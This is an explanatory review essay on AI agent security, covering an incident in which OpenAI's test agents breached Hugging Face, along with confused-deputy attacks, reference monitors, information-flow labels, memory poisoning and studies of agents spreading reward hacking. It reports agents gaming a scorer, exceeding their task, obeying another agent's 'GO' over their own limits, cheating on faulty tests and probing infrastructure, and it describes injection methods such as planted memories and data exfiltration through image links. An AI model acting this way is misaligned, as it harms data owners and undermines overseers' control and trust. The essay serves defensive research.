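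OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' intrusion as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents had been instructed to use one particular flaw in each target program. For many targets this could not work, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had a method for producing any flag. But they had read the benchmark's paper and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. The company's July statement said the motive was to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that learning how to fool the scorer was a stronger motive.

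Agents directed each other. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Other agents were the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because, according to its written reasoning, the task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so its approval was not valid.

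More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, although Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents knew it was unethical and outside their task. Some agents refused to join, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on scale. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model themselves. They relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lying in its work but were not confident they would have detected it.

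### The model as a possible attacker

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the components that enforce security. These include the operating system, the sandbox and the reference monitor, a mechanism outside the model that permits or refuses each requested action under a policy. The paper compares the model to a program on a computer. An operating system has to handle every program's requests safely, without first working out which programs are hostile. This position therefore doesn't depend on a theory of the model's goals. Dehghantanha's survey, by contrast, counts the model's weights among the trusted components, but it also requires a check on the model's outputs before the system acts on them.

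Classical machine-learning security describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and that description fits the OpenAI agents quite well. Their goal was a passing score. Their knowledge came partly from a published paper, which led them to a mistake about the scorer, and they could use each other's discoveries. They also kept finding new routes. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that agents had misused, and the rebuild erased an earlier message board. When the evaluations resumed, newly launched agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

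If this reading is right, a capable agent with a hard enough task will look for any weakness within its reach, and if one is repaired, it will look for another. Written rules should then give little protection. Wang and colleagues tested this in an offline imitation of how the incident began, with 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed to finish, and the configuration listed a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for it. In another run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 such agents still posted. The rule clearly failed to stop most of them, but the higher share doesn't show that it backfired, because that run also included a sentence about scoring.

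This reading recommends putting permission checks outside the model and testing them as if the model were trying to get past them. OpenAI has adopted part of this and is investing in using its own models to continuously test isolation against simulated attacks. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. That goes further than *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose argument doesn't depend on the model having motives.

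### The incident as an engineering failure

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* includes the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Supporters of this view can argue that an attacker normally wants something from the victim or wants to hurt it. The agents gained nothing from Hugging Face's loss and turned to the company only because of a test they could not pass. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the event an "autonomous AI attack" that no human directed, which leaves no obvious attacker.

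The test itself explains much of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An engineer would predict that the same model will behave much better with solvable tasks and normal safeguards, and there is evidence for this. Wang and colleagues changed one line of the configuration in their imitation to list a read-only service instead of the message board. None of the 70 agents posted on the board, though it was still running. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been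 running its monitors on these evaluations.

On this view, test designers should remove impossible tasks or reward an agent for reporting them, and companies should protect internal tests as well as they protect products. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

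A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough at this scale, since it would leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. This estimate is crude because the agents copied one another, but copying also means that a few agents can be enough. For example, a single agent opened the main message board.

### Where the two readings differ

The readings differ most over agents whose tasks are possible. If impossible tasks caused the behaviour, agents with ordinary tasks should almost never show it, but OpenAI found otherwise when it reviewed its training records. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, had obtained the original and copied it into its answer. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and training went on to reward them. Better test design would not have removed a habit the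 model had already learned in training. But a hundredfold difference between two settings is hard to explain if the model is set on attacking whatever surrounds it.

Engineers who treat the incident as an accident can also underestimate the risk. A rare weakness matters little if faults occur at random, but these agents searched for rare weaknesses and told each other what they found. This behavior strengthens Carlini and colleagues' case for adversarial testing even of systems that nobody is trying to attack.

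Permission checks can be designed without settling this dispute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". In the shop, checking each refund against the delivery records stops an unjustified refund whether it results from a dishonest customer, a confused one or a model that closes cases too readily. Such checks can also prevent some accidents in ordinary use. However, they enforce only the refund rules as the shop wrote them, and according to the paper, verifying that a written policy captures what people intended is an unsolved problem.

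A more basic objection is that capable models will eventually get past any such mechanism, and the Hugging Face incident seems to support this. The paper argues that the incident does not prove containment is impossible, because OpenAI's safeguards did not apply established security principles across the whole boundary. That is a fair reply about one incident, but it does not show that anyone can build a complete boundary around a model that keeps improving, and the paper concedes that building one is difficult.

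Whether to use the word "attacker" matters more once something has gone wrong. Investigators who assume there was an attacker try to find out who it was and how to keep them out. Hugging Face reasonably did this in the first week, but the most useful information was at OpenAI. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

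## Is the model the victim, or the means of the attack?

When a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the wrong label is the failure, and testers can count such labels. An agent, however, can cause a loss in a mailbox, a database or a bank account with output that every other program accepts. Suppose an AI office assistant reads a stranger's email asking for a confidential contract and sends the contract. The stranger has used the model to get the contract, and the model still works as well as it did before.

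*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article from the security company NCC Group, describes three roles a model can have in a system. It can be an asset that someone may want to steal or corrupt, a control that protects something else, as a spam filter does, or a threat actor from which designers must protect the rest of the system. Classical research dealt with models as assets and controls. The article recommends treating language models as potential threat actors, especially when they read untrusted data, and denying them any access that an attacker should not have. *AGATE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, likewise assesses security by changes to files, credentials and other things on the host machine.

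### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a similar failure in a program without any machine learning. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

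Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. An agent can fail in the same way.

| Step | Hardy's compiler | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives the program authority | Staff let it write to any file in its directory | An employee lets it read files and send email |
| A person without that authority supplies text | A customer enters the name of the billing file | A stranger's email asks for the contract |
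| The program acts on the text | It asks to open the billing file | The model requests an email with the contract attached |
| The system checks the program's authority | The operating system lets it write | The mail service lets it send |
| The loss falls elsewhere | On the billing records | On the contract's owner |

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not supply one.

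This works because the compiler's code keeps the two files apart. An agent's model doesn't separate its inputs this way, so its request to send a file includes no reliable record of whose text led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The article also includes a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant could not send out the contract after reading the stranger's email, but it could not do much else either. With text from twenty people in its context, as in the earlier inbox example, it would keep only the privileges that all twenty share.

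Researchers use "confused deputy" in two senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the agent has a permission that the user lacks:

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

Here R is the set of permitted pairs. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term whenever injected content makes an authorised agent use its authority for an attacker's goal. The stolen contract fits only this wider sense, because the employee was allowed to send it. The two cases need different remedies, because running the agent with the user's permissions would block the salary lookup but not the theft of the contract.

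Capabilities can still limit the damage. *DelegateGuard* (2026) turns the user's authorisation into a grant that covers a purpose and certain operations and destinations. An agent that passes work to another agent can narrow the grant but never widen it. This would block the stranger's address unless the user had included it. The paper also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, such as a public web page that the agent maintains.

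Checking where a value came from is not enough either, because an address from the company's own trusted directory may still belong to the wrong colleague. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 attacks that used trusted values the user had never requested, and a check on origin alone let all 50 through.

### Security that does not depend on the model

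In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that designers had built existing systems to contain accidents and had never planned for a malicious user. The study's panel assumed that a user could write and run hostile programs. It also distrusted penetration testing, because when testers fail to break in, nobody knows whether the system is secure or the testers were not good enough.

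*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this way of thinking to agents, with the model in place of the hostile user's program. Its argument has three premises.

Nobody can guarantee what a model will do. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences built into vision models, and they have done the same with language models without much more effort. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but the argument that a system is secure should still hold if someone replaces the model with a different one.

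The model can do harm only through the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which an agent reads or changes protected resources. Designers should therefore state their security policy there, as limits on actions and on where data may go. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly recommends an authorisation decision at every tool call. In its view, the right person must have authorised the particular action for the current task, even if the agent's credential is valid.

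A reference monitor, separate from the model, must enforce the policy. *Kairos* (2026) gives the traditional requirements for one: attackers cannot tamper with it, every action passes through it, and it is small enough for people to validate. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, which NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the protection mechanisms in a system that together enforce its security policy. For an agent, these include the host's operating system, the sandbox and the policy itself, and if any of them fails, enforcement is no longer guaranteed.

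Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a printer's invoice for €480. The policy permits one payment of up to €480 to the account in the company's supplier records. Hidden text in the invoice leads the model to request a payment of €4,800 to another account, and the monitor blocks it. The model has made a mistake, but no security violation has occurred under the paper's definition.

Now suppose the invoice is clean, but an attacker has changed the account number in the supplier records. The model requests the right amount for the listed account, the monitor correctly approves it, and the company loses €480. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a monitor with a mathematically proved core, acknowledges that a compromised directory can similarly supply a wrong address while the monitor follows its rule exactly. A count of model errors would miss this €480 loss but include the earlier case, in which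 the company lost nothing.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and the coding agent Devin, and identifies which of five established security principles each product violated. The paper's overview differs from its case descriptions on three of the attacks, so the table gives both counts.

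| Principle | What it requires | Violations in the overview | Violations in the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot change the trusted parts | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
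| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | 1 |

In one attack, a hostile document or website planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about a user between conversations. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. The case description lists three violations: outside text changed a store that the app trusted, the app could contact any server at any time, and private data reached an untrusted server. In an attack on the coding agent Amp, injected text made the agent edit its own settings file to approve malicious commands. This closely resembles Hardy's case, because a program with broad permission to write files changed one that should have been off limits.

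The eleven attacks are not a random sample. Ten come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations, and most of them steal data. That partly explains why secure information flow is on every list. Some classifications are also debatable. Claude Code's developers had wrongly listed a command as safe, which fits the paper's description of human error, but neither count includes it. The analysis shows that familiar security principles can describe attacks on agents. It is weaker evidence that those principles would have prevented the attacks, because the paper lists many of the necessary defences as open problems.

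Secure information flow is one of these. It usually labels each piece of data with its source and carries the labels along as programs use the data. When a language model combines several inputs, nobody can yet tell which of them influenced the output, so the output has to carry all their labels. After reading twenty people's text, the office assistant would attach twenty labels to everything it wrote. A monitor strict enough to stop the contract from being sent out would then block almost every email. People can approve exceptions, but the paper calls doing so securely a longstanding problem.

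### Two objections

The paper argues that making models more robust is not enough, because requests in ordinary language are ambiguous and a model's behaviour can change between runs or after a small change in its input. Adding a second model as a guard does not solve these problems, because attackers can develop a separate attack on each model and combine them. Some people think sufficiently robust models would be enough. Training and filters do stop many attacks, while outside controls are expensive and can block useful work.

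The reply about changing behaviour is persuasive, especially for large systems. If a model wrongly obeyed one hostile email in 10,000, an attacker who sent a million would succeed about a hundred times. The reply about ambiguity is less persuasive, because someone has to derive the monitor's policy from the same ambiguous request. But people can read and test a written policy before the agent acts.

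The opposite objection, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, is that capable models will defeat any containment. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests on their behalf and let them leave data for one another. The paper identifies violations of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow.

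It also argues that policies improve in a predictable way, because removing a permission never allows an action that the old policy refused. That is true only while the enforcement code works correctly, and a capable model would look for flaws in that code. The guarantees in *Kairos* hold even against a fully hostile agent, but they also assume that the host and the monitor are correct. The case for containment is therefore strongest when the trusted code is small enough to check thoroughly, and much weaker for a large, general-purpose service like the one in the incident.

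### What a policy can miss

A perfectly enforced policy can still be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a request in ordinary language and the formal policy derived from it should agree on what to allow in every situation the system can reach. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay "my usual bills", and the policy permits payments to anyone the user has paid at least three times, up to the largest previous amount. The policy would refuse the first bill from a new electricity company, which the user probably wants to pay, but allow a second payment of last month's rent, which the user does not want.

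No one can check this agreement directly, because the request has no single exact meaning. According to the paper, any automatic comparison will be probabilistic, and existing systems typically let a language model write the policy and don't validate it. Mathematical proof helps little here, because even the proved monitor in *Agenra* cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Harm to the agent's owner

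Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests neglect harm to the organisation that deploys an agent. By their definition, an agent's actions cause owner-harm if they help to bring about a change after which

U(s′) < U(s₀)

where s₀ is the state of affairs before the actions, s′ is the state afterwards, and U measures how good a state is for the owner. The definition requires neither a model error nor an attacker. Its eight categories include leaked credentials, destroyed data and actions beyond the agent's authority. It does not cover everyone an agent can hurt, however. If a shop's agent gives away a customer's address and the shop suffers nothing, there is no owner-harm.

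Zhang and Jiang tested Nous, a guard that decides whether to block an agent's actions, on two benchmarks with different attackers. In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is the user. The benchmark expands 110 openly malicious requests, such as buying a forged passport, into 440 tasks in 11 categories of harm. An agent scores if it completes the task competently with simulated tools, so a jailbreak that makes the model less capable counts for less.

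Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, made the user honest and placed the attacker's text in tool outputs. They built four simulated environments with mailboxes, bank accounts and similar services, and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
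| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each AgentDojo run, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved. AgentDojo therefore mostly measures the loss an attack causes, and the model counts as the means of the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 combinations by 2026.

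Nous blocked all 176 harmful AgentHarm scenarios in the test and none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, its fixed rules alone blocked one of the 27 attacker goals (3.7%). With a language model added to judge actions, it blocked four (14.8%), but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 5.9% to 32.5%.

The guard stopped 14.8% of attacker goals in an evaluation without a live attacker. The other 85% of injections would not necessarily succeed against a real agent, because an injection also has to work on the agent's own model. Debenedetti and colleagues' attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents of 2024.

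Much of the gap comes from the guard's fixed rules. Zhang and Jiang derived them from patterns in AgentHarm, where dangerous actions often involve running scripts or reading system files, so the perfect score on that benchmark is not surprising. The rules barely covered the tools that AgentDojo's attackers use to send money, write emails and change calendars.

The guard also had no access to the user's request. A payment of a plausible amount to an unfamiliar account is harmless if the user requested it, but theft if an injected instruction caused it. Zhang and Jiang estimate that a guard that could compare each action with the user's goal would block 40–60% of the attacks. But in a pilot with 12 tasks, just adding the goal to the guard's input blocked the attack in only one task (8.3%).

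The control was an ordinary language model, asked without special preparation whether each action was harmful. It caught about 63% of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59% of the AgentDojo goals, but also flagged about 16% of the harmless AgentHarm scenarios. The similar detection rates suggest that the owner-harm tasks are probably not much harder to recognise in general. The comparison with Nous on AgentDojo isn't fair, though, because the language model was given a description of the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker, while Nous had to judge the agent's actions.

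We can therefore learn a lot about Nous from the scores, but little about guards in general. Zhang and Jiang's more general claim needs no experiment. Sending a file to an outside address is fine if the company's lawyer uses that address, but a leak if the company has never heard of it. A guard that sees only the action will treat both cases alike and be wrong about one of them. A comparison of 27 tasks with one guard cannot show how often this matters in practice.

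### Where the older picture still fits

Some models are the security control. If a bank blocks every card payment that its fraud model scores above a threshold, the score determines whether a payment goes through. A missed fraud costs roughly the amount of the payment, and a false alarm annoys one customer. The number of errors, ideally weighted by the harm they cause, is then a good measure of security, and evasion and poisoning are the right attacks to test for. The same goes for a malware detector.

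Agents often contain such models. One example is the filter that missed the EchoLeak email. Another is the language-model check in Zhang and Jiang's guard. In 60 hijacking scenarios, it allowed 30 actions that fixed rules then caught by looking at file contents and sequences of commands. They attribute this to injected text that misled the check. They wrote the scenarios after tuning the guard, so the numbers are only suggestive, but they are a reason to test how well a guard model itself resists attack.

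A model's answer can also do the damage without any tool call. David C's example of hidden text in a CV is close to classical evasion because the attacker wants a better score from the model and gets it. One AgentDojo attack puts advertising into a hotel's description so that the agent recommends the hotel to the user. Nous could not block this attack because there was no action to inspect, and a reference monitor at the tools would have the same problem.

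## Can an agent be judged one input and one output at a time?

Classical tests assume that all harm is visible in the answer, like a biased hotel recommendation that a tester who knows the hotels can mark wrong. Chu argues that attacks on agents are different because harm can come from "the composition of authorized actions", with no single action responsible. Agents also save information in their own memory or in files that other agents read, so an input may cause harm weeks later or through a different agent.

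### Two permitted steps

Suppose Ana works in purchasing and has an assistant that is allowed to read all her files and email the company's suppliers. While preparing a briefing for her, the assistant reads one of those files, a confidential plan to close the Lyon office. Later in the same session, a supplier asks about deliveries, and the assistant replies, "We won't need anything in Lyon after March."

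The policy allows both steps. The email would be routine if the assistant had taken the date from the delivery schedule, which the supplier also receives. But the date came from the closure plan, so the email reveals the closure. No checker that receives only the email can tell these two cases apart. A rule about single steps could prevent the leak only by stopping the assistant from reading the plan or from emailing suppliers, and Ana needs it to do both.

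In the earlier attack on Claude Code, the agent was also allowed to read the secret keys and to run the network command that leaked them. The command was ping, which looks up a computer's name before contacting it, and the agent had put the keys into that name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares ordinary access control to a gate, because it controls only whether the agent gets the information, not what the agent then does with it.

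### Labels that travel with the data

That is the job of information-flow control, the tracking of labelled data mentioned earlier. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label for agents. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity label lists the people who may have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine too:

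readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people allowed to read both sources are allowed to read the result, and anyone who wrote either source may have influenced it. Before a message goes out, a monitor checks that every recipient is on the list of allowed readers. In Ana's case, her colleague Ben wrote the delivery schedule and her manager Carla wrote the closure plan.

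| The assistant reads | Readers of this document | Readers of anything written afterwards | Writers who may have influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery schedule | Ana, Ben, supplier | Ana, Ben, supplier | Ben |
| Closure plan | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ben, Carla |
| Supplier's email to Ana | Ana, supplier | Ana | Ben, Carla, supplier |

After the first document, the assistant may write to the supplier. After the second it may not, and the monitor blocks the email about Lyon. After the third, it may write only to Ana. It can't reply to the supplier's email or send Ben a note about two files he is allowed to read.

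A stricter policy also uses the list of writers and permits actions with consequences only if everyone on it is trusted. Rewording doesn't help an attacker here, because a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted (*SPA*, 2026).

The list of readers can only shrink, and the list of writers can only grow. Since nobody can yet tell which inputs a language model used, even irrelevant documents count toward both lists. The monitor has to treat the supplier's email as an influence on the assistant's message to Ben, even though the assistant may have ignored it.

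*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this build-up label creep and simulates how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. Each task had 20 tool calls divided among five agents, and some calls brought in sensitive data. The simulation measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent that had already received some. With four sensitive calls, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points over direct communication. Using more agents lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep. The simulation contained no language model and didn't measure how many tasks would fail, so it shows how labels spread but not how much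 they would disrupt a company's work.

Someone therefore has to approve exceptions, or designers have to keep sensitive text away from the model that chooses the actions. Even then, labels miss some leaks. Suppose an assistant reads Ana's medical results and books an appointment with a cancer specialist. The booking contains no text from the results, but anyone who can see her calendar learns something about them. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that information does not flow directly from one place to another. To prevent leaks through the agent's choices as well, a system would have to block almost any visible action after the agent had read something private, which they consider too restrictive.

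### SpAIware

Ana could clear the accumulated labels by starting a new session, because the old documents would no longer be in the context. This doesn't work if the assistant keeps memory between sessions.

The earlier example of an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory is SpAIware, an attack that security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in 2024. His account on Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes how it worked in the macOS app. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a hostile page. The planted memory was an instruction to add an invisible image to every future answer, with the conversation in the image's web address. ChatGPT loads its memories into each new conversation, so the leak continued after the user left the page.

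Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version, and the macOS and Android apps later came out without effective protection. OpenAI began rolling out memory in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May, Rehberger reported that web pages could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

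The decision in May is understandable if a false memory is just another wrong output. A false memory alone might make ChatGPT get a user's age wrong. It became spyware only when combined with the image flaw and with later conversations, in which the user typed nothing hostile and visited no hostile page. A tester who examined one of those conversations without the stored memory would not find what caused the leak.

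The September fix closed the route used to send the data out, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory. Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories regularly.

### How often does a poisoned memory matter later?

SpAIware demonstrated such an attack on one product, and Chu found no benchmark up to April 2026 that tested attacks across sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one, built by joining AgentDojo's tasks into sequences. The main experiment used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, each sequence limited to one kind of work, such as banking. Every task ran in a separate session with a fresh context, to which the program added whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker's only action was to add text to one tool output in the first session.

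The researchers tested five memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. They used a plain version of the attacker's text and a version that another model had revised repeatedly to affect as many later tasks as possible. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

| Memory system | Plain text: first session | Plain text: later sessions | Optimised text: first session | Optimised text: later sessions | Optimised text: sequences with at least one later attack |
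|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25% | 21% | 19% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 8% | 4% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 24% | 15% | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 23% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 67% |

The attack worked best in the session where it arrived when it used plain text, but optimised text worked better later in all five systems. A test that stopped after the first session would have measured a 4% attack success rate for Graphiti, although the attack reached at least one later task in 30% of the sequences. It would also have made the optimised text look less dangerous than the plain text in three of the five systems.

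Memory can also make an attack harder to remove. When the agent follows a poisoned entry, it may record what it did, and the record becomes a second poisoned entry. In A-MEM, of the later sessions that retrieved the optimised text, 63% retrieved at least one entry created this way, so deleting the original entry would not have removed the attack.

The attack was weaker when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, then ran sequences that mixed four kinds of work. The share of sequences with a later attack ranged from none in Letta to 45% in Memora, and no system carried out the attacker's goal in more than about 5% of later sessions. A well-used assistant is probably safer than a new one, but even a 5% rate is too high for actions such as forwarding invoices to a stranger.

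Filters that inspect each input are particularly weak against attacks on an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents come to store text. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, save whatever seems relevant, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the attacker doesn't need to write an instruction, and a false statement about which account a supplier uses looks like any other useful fact. Across two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, about half of the attacks got their content stored.

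### Cheating without an attacker

Harm can also travel from one agent to another, but most research has not looked for this. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 experimental studies and found that most of the evidence came from agents working alone.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions told them not to write code for particular test inputs and to report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In most conditions, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.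 The rates below come from several of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

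No attacker is involved. Nobody gave the agents a hostile instruction or changed a model, and the instructions forbade the cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated when none had been planted. In one experiment with live teams, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work was in the record. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the agents' instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

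A careful reader of the code can spot each cheat from a single output, and the AI reviewer approved only one of 172. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Catching the bad output did not undo its effect, because another agent had also received it as input. A developer who tested this model alone would expect it to cheat about once in 14 tries, so they would underestimate how often it cheats in a team with one accepted cheat in its files.

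Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. On the first problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The habit seems to depend on the context, which makes it easier to remove than a habit learned in training.

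The size of the effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the models may rank differently under other conditions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the first cheats came from agents trained to cheat, and Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in those experiments. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident also picked up methods from a shared message board, so copying also happens outside planned experiments.

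### Text written to spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied text deliberately designed to spread. A model revised the text over many generations and kept the versions that infected the most agents. In one set-up, agents exchanged messages in pairs and their contexts were wiped between sessions, so an infected agent could pass the text on in a later session only if it had saved it in a file.

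Agents that saved the text in the file that the program loads at the start of every session infected their next partner 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it. If each agent infects a partner with probability p, the text keeps spreading when each agent meets more than about 1/p others, which means at least two partners at 55% and at least six at 17%.

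Some of these texts made agents delete a user's files or run an unknown program, but Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, and the texts mostly failed on an imitation social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against new texts developed to overcome the warning.

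Warnings worked much less well against Vaid's accepted cheats. The two studies used different models and tasks and put the warnings in different places, so their results aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for the difference is that a stranger's message asking an agent to rewrite its own instructions and recruit others looks suspicious once somebody has pointed out the pattern, while a teammate's accepted code looks like a solution to the problem at hand.

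### What adversarial reinforcement learning already covered

Researchers in classical machine learning could fairly object that they had studied sequences long before language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time, and people have attacked such programs for years. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a recent attack on teams of such programs, which might control delivery drones. The attacker alters what some of the drones observe in order to maximise

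J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ], with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε for each altered observation

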